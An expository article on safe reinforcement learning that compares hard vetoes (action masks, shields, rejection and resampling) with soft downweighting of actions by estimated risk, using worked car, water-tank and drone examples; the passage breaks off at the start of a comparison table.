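# Hard Vetoes and Soft Downweighting as Constraints on a Learned Policy

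## Policies, risk estimates and two ways to constrain them

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Programs that drive cars, play chess or write text can follow policies, and many learn them from data or from trial and error. A learned policy may give some probability to harmful actions because training rewarded something else or because the program has met a situation that training never covered. There are two basic ways to constrain such a policy. A hard veto sets the probability of some actions to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. Soft downweighting multiplies each action's probability by a factor that falls as its estimated risk rises, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

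Hard vetoes and soft downweighting are clearest in safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep a program from doing damage both while it learns and afterwards. Developers of language models face much the same choice, since they can block an answer or make it less likely. So do operators of online platforms, who can remove a post or show it to fewer people.

### How a policy turns scores into actions

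Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and then giving it a number, the reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where nobody tells the rider the correct handlebar angle and the rider learns from staying up or falling over.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between zero and one. The name refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no need to know how the agent got there. Real systems often break this assumption, since a camera sees only part of the road. The policy, which researchers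 write as $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 3.25. Because the return includes later rewards, an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one, such as flying a drone away from its users to recharge.

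A language model fits the same description. Bista treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens generated so far as the state.

The probabilities themselves usually come from a neural network. For each action the network outputs a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

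$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a minimal example with four actions whose logits all equal 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Raising one logit to 2 increases that action's probability to about 0.48 and lowers the other three to about 0.17 each. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

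The softmax never outputs an exact zero for a finite logit. If a harmful action's logit is ten points below that of the only alternative, its probability is still about one in 22,000, so a system that makes this choice a million times would take the harmful action about 45 times on average. Training can lower the logit further, but an exact zero has to be imposed from outside the softmax. Multiplying an action's probability by a factor $w$ and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one has the same effect as adding $\ln w$ to the action's logit. Soft downweighting is therefore equivalent to subtracting a finite penalty from the logits of risky actions, and a hard veto to subtracting an infinite one.

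### Reward, cost and risk

A designer can fold safety into the reward, by taking off points for a collision, say. The trouble is that one number then has to carry two kinds of information, and a large enough gain in speed can pay for a crash. The constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. As *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving, sets it out, each step yields a reward $r$ and, separately, a cost $c$. The agent has to maximise the accumulated reward while the accumulated cost stays, on average, at or below a limit $d$:

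$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The cost may measure a physical quantity, or it may be 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. If the cost is 0 or 1, the episode ends at the first harm, and there is no discounting, then the expected total cost is the probability of harm.

A limit of this kind applies to whole courses of action, so it does not settle whether the car may accelerate now. To decide that, the system needs a risk estimate, which is the estimated probability that an action in a given situation leads to harm. Risk estimates can come from several sources and do not all measure the same thing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) computes the probability from sensor readings and a short list of logical rules about what causes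 a crash, usually looking one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of the environment to calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as it can after the action in question, so the figure understates the risk for an agent that then behaves less carefully.

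Whether an action seems safe can depend on how far ahead its risk is estimated. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, point out that accelerating towards a green light may be safe at first but leave too little room to stop once the light turns red. They train a separate network to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre, not only its first step, will end safely.

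*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys systems that use a binary safety function, which returns one for an action it can verify as safe and zero for any other. The function may reject harmless actions, but it never accepts a dangerous one as long as its model covers everything relevant to safety in the real system. A veto can use these values directly, but downweighting needs finer-grained ones, because with only ones and zeros it becomes a veto.

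### A car with uncertain sensors

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Its sensors detect obstacles in front and on either side, but they are noisy, so each reading is the probability of an obstacle. The base policy, which is the policy before any constraint is applied, accelerates about half the time. The front sensor now reports a probable obstacle.

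A hard veto forbids any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If accelerating is above the threshold, its probability drops to zero and the probabilities of the other four actions rise by the same factor, so an action that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Soft downweighting makes accelerating less likely without ruling it out. It also changes the relative probabilities of the other four. If an obstacle is more likely on the right than on the left, turning right becomes less likely relative to turning left, even if both risks are below the threshold.

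Soft downweighting and a veto differ in their weight function, which maps an action's estimated risk to the factor that multiplies its probability. For soft downweighting the function decreases as risk rises, while for a veto it stays at one up to a threshold and then drops to zero. The question is what we gain and lose by forbidding a risky action instead of only making it rarer.

How well each constraint works depends largely on the accuracy of the risk estimate. If the front sensor has detected a drifting plastic bag, the veto rules out a harmless and perhaps useful action every time the reading recurs, and an agent that is still learning never finds out that the action was harmless. If the obstacle is real, a car under downweighting will still sometimes drive into it, and these collisions accumulate over many trips. If the sensor underrates a real obstacle and the estimate falls just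 below the threshold, the veto leaves the probability of accelerating unchanged, or raises it by removing some other action. Downweighting will usually still reduce that probability at least slightly.

Constraints can be compared by their residual risk and permissiveness. Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains once the constraint is in force. Permissiveness is how much of the policy's acceptable behaviour the constraint leaves unchanged. A constraint that stops a car from ever moving leaves very little residual risk on most roads, but it isn't permissive because it also prevents acceptable driving.

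Both constraints also have trouble when no action is safe. When a car skids, every action may exceed the risk threshold, and a veto then leaves nothing to choose from unless the designer has provided a fallback. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by judging each action against the safest one available, so at least one is always allowed. Downweighting always leaves some actions available as long as its factors stay above zero. But if all the risks are equally high, the factors cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and the car follows its base policy unchanged.

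### Three places where a constraint can act

Designers can intervene in the reward during training, in the action probabilities, or in the chosen action just before the system carries it out.

Changing the reward affects what the agent learns, but the agent can still try every action. It may therefore be unsafe early in training, and although it usually becomes safer later, there is no formal guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues call such methods "soft constraints", a confusing term here because it refers to including safety in the training objective, not to reweighting a policy. The size of the penalty also needs some tuning. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game and deducted points for each invalid command. On the smallest map, the average score per game was 40 with a deduction of 0.01 and zero with a deduction of 1. The commands in that experiment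 were invalid rather than dangerous, but a designer who penalizes collisions also has to find the right size for the penalty.

Constraints on the action probabilities apply after the network scores the actions and before the system draws one. An action mask, a list of allowed and forbidden actions, acts as a hard veto at this point. Soft downweighting also applies here, but it gives each action a graded factor instead of a yes or no.

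The last opportunity comes after the system has drawn an action but before it executes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a component outside the policy that checks proposed actions and changes those it classifies as unsafe. The paper also describes a version that acts earlier and gives the agent a list of safe actions, which makes it a mask. If the system responds to a rejection by drawing from the base policy until an action passes, the outcome has the same probabilities as a mask. If it substitutes a fixed emergency action such as braking, braking receives all the probability of the rejected actions, whereas a mask would share it among the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues list two further options, a random safe action and the safe action closest to the rejected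 one, which for a steering angle might mean a slightly gentler turn. Downweighting can also work at this stage. If the system accepts each proposed action with a probability equal to its weight, and otherwise draws again, its actions follow the reweighted policy.

The comparison between vetoes and downweighting mainly concerns constraints on the action probabilities and the chosen action. A constraint in either place takes effect from the first step, before the agent has learned anything, and can also be added to a finished policy without retraining. A penalty in the reward has neither advantage, but it remains relevant because a designer can use it instead of either constraint or combine it with one.

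### Where the two ideas came from

Masks originated in the rules of games. The network behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, spreads its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable chess moves, most of them illegal in any given position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes setting the probability of the illegal moves to zero and rescaling the rest. The video game Dota 2 has a list of more than 1.8 million actions, and one drawn at random is typically invalid. These masks depend on the rules, which settle with certainty what is legal, and not on any estimate of risk. A mask for dangerous actions uses the same mechanism but lacks that certainty about which actions to exclude.

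Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with circuits too complex to verify in full, such as a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to pedestrians, traffic and the weather in ways that nobody can check completely, but the two roads must never have a green light at the same time. A small added circuit, the shield, monitors the controller's output and corrects it only when necessary, and as little as possible. Two years later, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where the learned policy is the component that nobody can fully verify.

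The third strand responds to uncertainty. Early shields sorted actions into safe and unsafe, which suits a traffic light better than a car with noisy sensors. Jansen and colleagues introduced a "probabilistic shield", which tolerates a small chance of harm. It is still a hard veto, because it calculates probabilities but then blocks every action that is too much riskier than the safest one. The probabilistic shields of Yang and colleagues use soft downweighting. They feed the uncertain readings straight into the policy and reweight every action by its estimated safety. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a shield as any function that takes the history so far and a set of action probabilities and returns another set of action probabilities. That definition covers both operations, so readers cannot tell from the word "shield" in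 a paper's title which one its method uses.

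## Hard vetoes: masks, rejection and shields

A hard veto needs a set of allowed actions for every situation. If $A(s)$ is the allowed set in state $s$, the veto turns the base policy $\pi$ into

$$\pi_A(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)\,/\,Z(s) & \text{if } a \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } Z(s) = \sum_{b \in A(s)} \pi(b \mid s)$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the total probability that the base policy gives to allowed actions. The new policy is the base policy conditioned on choosing an allowed action. In the car example of Yang and colleagues, the base policy accelerates with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.2, and brakes, turns left or does nothing with probability 0.1 each. If only accelerating is vetoed, $Z = 0.5$ and the other four probabilities double.

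Among all policies that never take a forbidden action, the conditioned one is closest to the base policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For any policy $q$ that uses only allowed actions,

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = D(q \,\|\, \pi_A) + \ln \frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_A$. So $\ln(1/Z)$ is the smallest disturbance the veto can cause. It is about 0.69 for the car, but 4.6 for a policy that puts 99% of its probability on forbidden actions.

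### Four ways to carry out a veto

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods for provably safe reinforcement learning into masking, replacement and projection. Rejection with resampling is a fourth. All four rule out the forbidden actions completely, but they treat the remaining ones differently. For the car with a veto on accelerating, the probabilities are:

| Action | Base policy | Mask, or reject and resample | Replace with a random safe action | Replace with braking |
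|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

Only masking and rejection keep the allowed actions in proportion, so only they are hard vetoes in the strict sense.

**Masking.** With discrete actions, the system checks each action and sets the logits of the forbidden ones to a very large negative number in place of minus infinity. If the agent instead estimates the value of each action and takes the best, the mask limits its search to allowed actions. Both methods need the full set of allowed actions before the agent chooses, and finding that set can be slow. If the system can verify only one or two actions in time, the agent has almost no choice and can't learn properly.

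Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to mask because they can't be checked one by one. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes three masks for this case. The distributional mask is the exact counterpart of the formula above, with an integral in place of the sum. It sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest. The integral has no closed form, so the system approximates it numerically. It draws each action by a random walk inside the allowed set, with $N^3$ steps for an action with $N$ dimensions.

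The other two masks take less computation but squeeze the whole action space into the allowed set. The ray mask, for example, moves every action along a straight line towards the centre of the set. Krasowski and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler version for ranges of numbers. If a car can steer anywhere from −1 to 1 but only −0.2 to 0.2 is safe, the rescaling turns a proposed angle of 0.1 into 0.02, even though 0.1 was already safe. These masks prevent forbidden actions as reliably as a veto does, but they also change acceptable ones, so they are less permissive.

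**Rejecting and resampling.** The system checks only the action that the policy proposes and draws again if that action fails. This works for both discrete and continuous actions, and it doesn't require listing the actions or computing an integral. It can be slow, because the average number of draws is $1/Z$. The car needs two draws on average, but a policy that puts 99.9% of its probability on forbidden actions needs a thousand. Yang and colleagues call the procedure "very inefficient" for this reason.

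**Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for either a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. Random replacement spreads the probability of the unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones, which makes the policy more uniform and increases exploration. It also requires the set of safe actions. A failsafe action does not, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option in complex situations where there is no time to compute that set. Both kinds work in discrete and continuous action spaces. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a gentler variant in which the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield selects a different action only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

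**Projection** executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. This requires a measure of distance, which discrete actions often lack. Braking, for example, is not obviously closer to turning left than to turning right. Continuous actions usually have such a measure, but projection moves every forbidden proposal to the edge of the allowed set, where a small error in the boundary matters most. If a car may steer up to 0.2 and its policy proposes larger angles 30% of the time, it will steer at exactly 0.2 in 30% of cases.

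A shield can work better when it picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024) tested a shield on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. After losing its distance sensor's data, one trained agent succeeded in 22% of runs and crashed in the other 78%. With a shield against collisions and repetitive movements, it succeeded in 47%. When the shield also chose the safe turn closest to the one the agent had proposed, success rose to 69%. Agents with working sensors gained two percentage points at most, presumably because the shield seldom had to correct them.

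### How the classical shield finds the allowed actions

All of these methods require a way to tell which actions are safe. The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues computes the safe actions in advance from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must cover everything the environment might do that could affect whether the rule is met.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and one to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy.

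The method treats this as a game between the agent and the environment. At each step the environment picks any water flow that the model permits, and the agent opens or closes the valve. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule, and the winning region is the set of states from which it can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* how to find this region by working backwards. The algorithm first marks the states that break the rule as dangerous. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining states are the winning region, and the agent may take any action that is certain to lead to one of them.

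For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres doesn't yet break the rule, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case six litres would flow in and none would flow out, bringing the level to 100 litres. The rule doesn't contain the 93-litre limit, which the shield derives by looking ahead.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield has two properties. The first, safety (which they call correctness), means that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. The second, minimal interference, means that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. The shield therefore never overrides an agent that already follows the rule in all such environments.

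The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model, though. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, because the level can reach only 98.5. The shield still blocks that action because the model includes inflows of up to two litres per second. A more precise model would give a more permissive shield with the same guarantee.

The classical shield also doesn't account for how likely harm is, so it forbids an action that could lead to a crash once in a billion times as well as one that nearly always does. Heck and colleagues note that it may therefore block most actions. But they also prove that once a rule allows some risk, no shield can guarantee both safety and minimal interference in every environment.

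### From a graded risk to a yes or no

The usual remedy is a threshold $\delta$ on the estimated risk:

$$A_\delta(s) = \{\, a : \text{risk}(s, a) \le \delta \,\}$$

Setting $\delta$ to zero forbids every action with any estimated risk, as the classical shield does.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that carries out the whole procedure. The user supplies a safety property and a model of the environment reduced to its safety-relevant features. In the paper's code example, the property concerns the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. Before training, the library calculates this probability for every action in every state, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and stores the results. The user then sets a threshold, 0.05 in the example. During training, a translation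 function matches each observation to a state of the model, and the library looks up the stored risks and gives the agent a list of allowed and forbidden actions.

Suppose the stored risks in some state are 0.01 for turning left, 0.04 for going straight on and 0.20 for turning right. A threshold of 0.05 allows the first two, and a threshold of 0.02 allows only the left turn. Changing the threshold doesn't require recomputing the risks. But the mask records only which actions are allowed, so with a threshold of 0.05 the agent is as free to go straight on as if the risk were zero.

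The choice of threshold can change a policy a great deal. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings in a wind that sometimes blew it off course. A shield limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Under the zero limit, the drone took a long detour around a building. Under either of the other limits, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and got more reward than with no shield or with the zero limit. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training. A small tolerance was worth having here, but the best value depends on the environment and on how bad a crash would be.

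### When no action is allowed

If the allowed set is empty, $Z$ is zero and the veto formula is undefined. The classical shield prevents this. Krasowski and colleagues give the general argument that if the system approves an action only when every state it might lead to is safe and has an approved action, an agent that starts in a safe state will always have an approved action.

A veto based on a risk threshold can run out of allowed actions even when the model is perfect and the agent has always followed the mask. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of taking a car onto an icy patch, where even the best response carries a 60% risk of a crash. If there is no other danger, the action's risk is 2.4%, so a threshold of 5% allows it. Once the car is on the ice, every action exceeds the threshold, so the veto blocks them all.

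In such a state, TempestPy allows the actions with the lowest risk, however high that is. On the ice it would allow a risk of 0.6, twelve times the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues also mention a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. Some projection-based systems plan several steps ahead, and if they can't find a safe new plan, they carry out the rest of the previous one. With any of these fallbacks, the veto still determines what the agent does but no longer keeps the risk below the threshold.

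Rules can also conflict with one another. Kim and colleagues gave their robot rules against collisions, but these alone left it moving back and forth, so they added rules against repeating a recent action in the same place. Sometimes the only actions that avoided a collision were ones the robot had just tried. With the longest memory and the coarsest classification of actions, the robot ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest classification, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but a formal check showed that it still could, which is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. Before deploying a shield, Kim and colleagues verify that it is "proper", meaning that it can supply a safe action in every state.

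The denominator can also be zero when allowed actions exist but the base policy never chooses any of them. A softmax policy always gives them some probability, but a policy that picks a single action in each state may not. Resampling would then go on forever. Heck and colleagues define the veto in this case as choosing uniformly among the allowed actions, which is safe but ignores the base policy.

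### Estimates close to the threshold

For the car that accelerates half the time, with a threshold of 0.05, a rise in the estimated risk of accelerating from 0.049 to 0.051 cuts the probability of accelerating from at least 0.5 to zero. Few sensors are that precise, so noise can push the estimate back and forth across the threshold, making the car alternate between two quite different policies while the road stays the same.

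In return, the threshold bounds the estimated risk of each decision. As long as some action passes, every remaining action has an estimated risk of at most $\delta$, so their average does too. The true risk may be higher if the estimates are wrong, and the bound does not limit the risk of a whole journey because it applies to one decision at a time.

A designer can allow for errors in the risk estimates by lowering the threshold. If estimates may be off by 0.02 in either direction and the true risk must not exceed 0.05, the threshold has to be 0.03. The veto will then sometimes forbid actions whose true risk is barely above 0.01. With less accurate estimates, the designer has to give up a larger number of harmless actions for the same level of safety.

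### When the model is wrong

A margin of this kind helps only if the designer knows roughly how large the errors can be. If the model leaves out something important, such as a second pipe that feeds the water tank, the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not apply. In their game, the agent wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. For the tank, all such cases lead to what they call a "paradise state", from which the agent can no longer lose. A shield built directly from that game would then allow every action, even though this might be when the agent most needs protection. A designer could have the system switch to an emergency action instead, but would have to add that to the construction.

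Even when the model is correct, the system can also misidentify its current state. TempestPy's translation function matches each observation to a state, and if it picks the wrong one, the agent receives a mask meant for a different situation. Pranger and Könighofer avoid the problem in their test environments by generating the model automatically from the environment's code, which isn't possible for a robot in a real building. Even in simulation, the robot with the disabled sensor data collided in about 1% of runs under the full shield, although the shield had access to the distance readings. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the robot's sensors could not fully observe, and expect that more sensors would prevent such collisions.

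## Soft downweighting: reweighting by estimated risk

A threshold reduces each risk estimate to a yes or no. Soft downweighting uses the estimate itself. If $r(a)$ is the estimated risk of action $a$ in the current state and $w$ is the weight function, the new policy is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, w(r(a))}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, w(r(b))}$$

The denominator is the average weight under the base policy. An action becomes more likely if its weight is above that average and less likely if it is below, so even a fairly risky action can gain probability when the base policy puts most of its probability on riskier ones.

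### Conditioning on safety

Yang and colleagues use the simplest weight function, the probability that the action is safe, or $1 - r(a)$. Their probabilistic shield turns the base policy into

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\, \pi(a \mid s) \qquad \text{with } P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_b P(\text{safe} \mid s, b)\, \pi(b \mid s)$$

By Bayes' rule, the reweighted policy is the base policy conditioned on the action turning out to be safe. We would get the same probabilities by drawing an action from the base policy, simulating whether it causes harm, and starting again if it does.

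In the car example, the sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with probability 0.2 and on the right with probability 0.5. The safety rules give a car that accelerates towards an obstacle a 0.9 chance of crashing, so accelerating has a risk of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Assume that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking and doing nothing are safe. Turning left then has a risk of 0.2 and turning right a risk of 0.5. The base policy accelerates half the time and turns right a fifth of the time, so its expected risk is

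$$0.5 \times 0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.48$$

and its average safety is 0.52. The shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.52, or about 0.27. Expected risk falls to 0.32.

The shield can never make the next step less safe according to its own model. To see why, let $S$ be the safety $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ of an action drawn from the base policy. The base policy's average safety is $\mathbb{E}[S]$. Under the shield each action's probability gains a factor of $S / \mathbb{E}[S]$, so the new average is

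$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} = \mathbb{E}[S] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]} \ge \mathbb{E}[S]$$

because a variance is never negative. Yang and colleagues prove the same inequality with Jensen's inequality. The second form also gives the size of the improvement, which for the car is 0.083 / 0.52, or about 0.16. There is no improvement if all the actions are equally safe, and the formula is undefined if they are all certain to cause harm.

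Any weight function $w$ changes the expected risk by $\operatorname{Cov}(w, r) / \mathbb{E}[w]$. This change cannot be positive if the weight never rises with risk, a condition that a veto also satisfies.

The shield's safety benefit depends on accurate risk estimates. Suppose the sensors are wrong and the only real obstacle is on the left. The shield raises the probability of turning left from 0.10 to 0.15, which increases the true risk of a crash. Even with correct estimates, the guarantee holds only on average. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the shield to several agents that learn side by side, and stresses that it makes behaviour safer in expectation without guaranteeing that each step is safe.

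The shield also has little effect on small risks. An action that causes a crash once in a hundred times keeps a weight of 0.99, so it loses almost nothing relative to a harmless one. One remedy is to estimate risk over a longer period. Yang and colleagues tried this in a version of Pac-Man by writing future moves into the safety rules. Looking four steps ahead instead of one increased the size of the compiled program from 116 to 373,676 and the evaluation time from 0.01 to 27 seconds. Ascari and colleagues avoid most of that computation by learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre, defined as the expected product of the safety of its steps, and applying the same reweighting formula to manoeuvres. A manoeuvre with ten steps that are each 98% safe gets a weight of about 0.82, which noticeably lowers its probability relative to a harmless one.

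### The smallest change that meets a risk limit

Another remedy is a steeper weight function. A designer might set a limit $d$ on the expected risk of the next action and look for the policy that meets it while departing as little as possible from the base policy. The answer depends on how one measures the departure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy $q$ from the base policy $\pi$, in a given state, is

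$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the two policies are to take an action, and the sum averages the fraction's logarithm over the actions that $q$ takes. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $q$ ever takes an action that $\pi$ never takes. $D(q \,\|\, \pi)$ and $D(\pi \,\|\, q)$ generally differ.

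With this measure, the closest policy that meets the limit has exponential weights:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda r(a)}}{Z_\lambda} \qquad \text{with } Z_\lambda = \sum_b \pi(b)\, e^{-\lambda r(b)}$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ controls how steeply the weight falls with risk. For a softmax policy, the reweighting is equivalent to subtracting $\lambda r(a)$ from each action's logit.

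The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives $\ln \pi(a) = \ln \pi_\lambda(a) + \lambda r(a) + \ln Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for any policy $q$,

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = D(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \ln Z_\lambda$$

Now choose $\lambda$ so that $\pi_\lambda$ has an expected risk of exactly $d$. Its divergence from the base policy is then $-\lambda d - \ln Z_\lambda$, because the first term on the right is zero. Any other policy that meets the limit has a larger divergence, because the first term is positive and $-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r]$ is at least $-\lambda d$. *ReSPO* (2026), a paper on learning from data that a different policy collected, uses this result for another purpose and credits it to Csiszár (1975).

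It remains to show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reweight actions by their predicted cost in this way and prove that the expected cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost. With risk in place of cost, this is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = -\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)$$

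As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the expected risk therefore falls smoothly from that of the base policy towards that of the least risky action. Each risk limit strictly between the two corresponds to exactly one value of $\lambda$. If the base policy already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy is unchanged. If the limit is below the risk of the least risky action, no policy can meet it.

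Solving for $\lambda$ in every state takes extra computation and controls only the next step. Kwon and colleagues' A-Lag method instead adjusts a single $\lambda$ from experience. It starts at zero, so the first episode runs under the base policy with no penalty. After each episode, A-Lag raises $\lambda$ if the total cost exceeded the budget and lowers it if the cost fell short. In their grid world, an episode that costs 8 against a budget of 5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. But the cost predictor predicts only the next step's cost, so a higher $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of a whole episode.

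With continuous actions, exponential weights can avoid the difficult integral that an exact mask requires. A-Lag does this by using a normal distribution for the policy and a quadratic function for the predicted cost, which makes the reweighted policy another normal distribution. Suppose a car's steering angle has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and the predicted cost is five times the square of the angle. With $\lambda = 5$, the mean moves to about 0.17, closer to straight ahead, and the variance shrinks to about 0.013.

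Exponential weights are the best choice only if KL divergence is the right measure of change. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which reweights a collection of simulated environments, notes that the chi-squared divergence leads to linear weights cut off at zero. This divergence sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. For actions, the weights are $1 - \beta r(a)$, or zero where this would be negative. With $\beta = 1$, these are the probabilistic shield's weights, so the shield makes the smallest chi-squared change of any policy with an expected risk no higher than its own. With $\beta = 2$, the same function vetoes some actions and downweights others, because every action with a risk of at least 0.5 gets a weight of zero while those below 0.5 get graded weights.

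### From steep weights to a veto

For two actions $a$ and $b$, the exponential form gives

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\pi_\lambda(b)} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\, e^{-\lambda (r(a) - r(b))}$$

Let $b$ be a least risky action among those the base policy ever takes. If $a$ is riskier than $b$, the ratio of $a$'s probability to $b$'s shrinks to zero as $\lambda \to \infty$. If $a$ and $b$ are equally risky, the ratio stays the same. In the limit, only the least risky actions remain, in their original proportions, which is a hard veto on everything else. The car would brake half the time and otherwise do nothing.

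This is the strictest veto that still leaves an action, and it is usually much stricter than a designer would choose. A veto with a threshold of 0.3 keeps the left turn at full weight, but a very large $\lambda$ removes it because a safer action is available. No value of $\lambda$ gives the same policy as that threshold.

Reducing one action's probability relative to another's by a factor of a thousand takes a $\lambda$ of about 6.9 divided by the difference in their estimated risks. For accelerating and braking that is about 10, but for two actions whose risks differ by 0.01 it is about 690. With $\lambda = 690$, an estimation error of 0.01 also changes the ratio a thousandfold. A large $\lambda$ therefore makes the weights sensitive to noise, much as a threshold is, but at every level of risk rather than only near the cutoff. A moderate $\lambda$ makes them far more stable. With $\lambda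 = 5$, a rise in estimated risk from 0.049 to 0.051 reduces an action's weight by only 1%, though it would trigger a veto set at 0.05.

Exponential weighting depends only on differences in risk, so it is also unaffected by an error that is the same for every action. If the sensors overstate every risk by 0.1, the reweighted policy stays the same, while a veto above 0.5 now also forbids the right turn. The drawback is that the reweighted policy also stays the same when the situation becomes more dangerous and every action's risk really does rise by, say, 0.3, whereas a threshold rules out more actions.

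### The car example in numbers

The table compares the constraints for the car, with probabilities rounded to two decimals.

| Action | Risk | Base policy | Probabilistic shield | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 5 | Veto above 0.5 | Veto above 0.3 |
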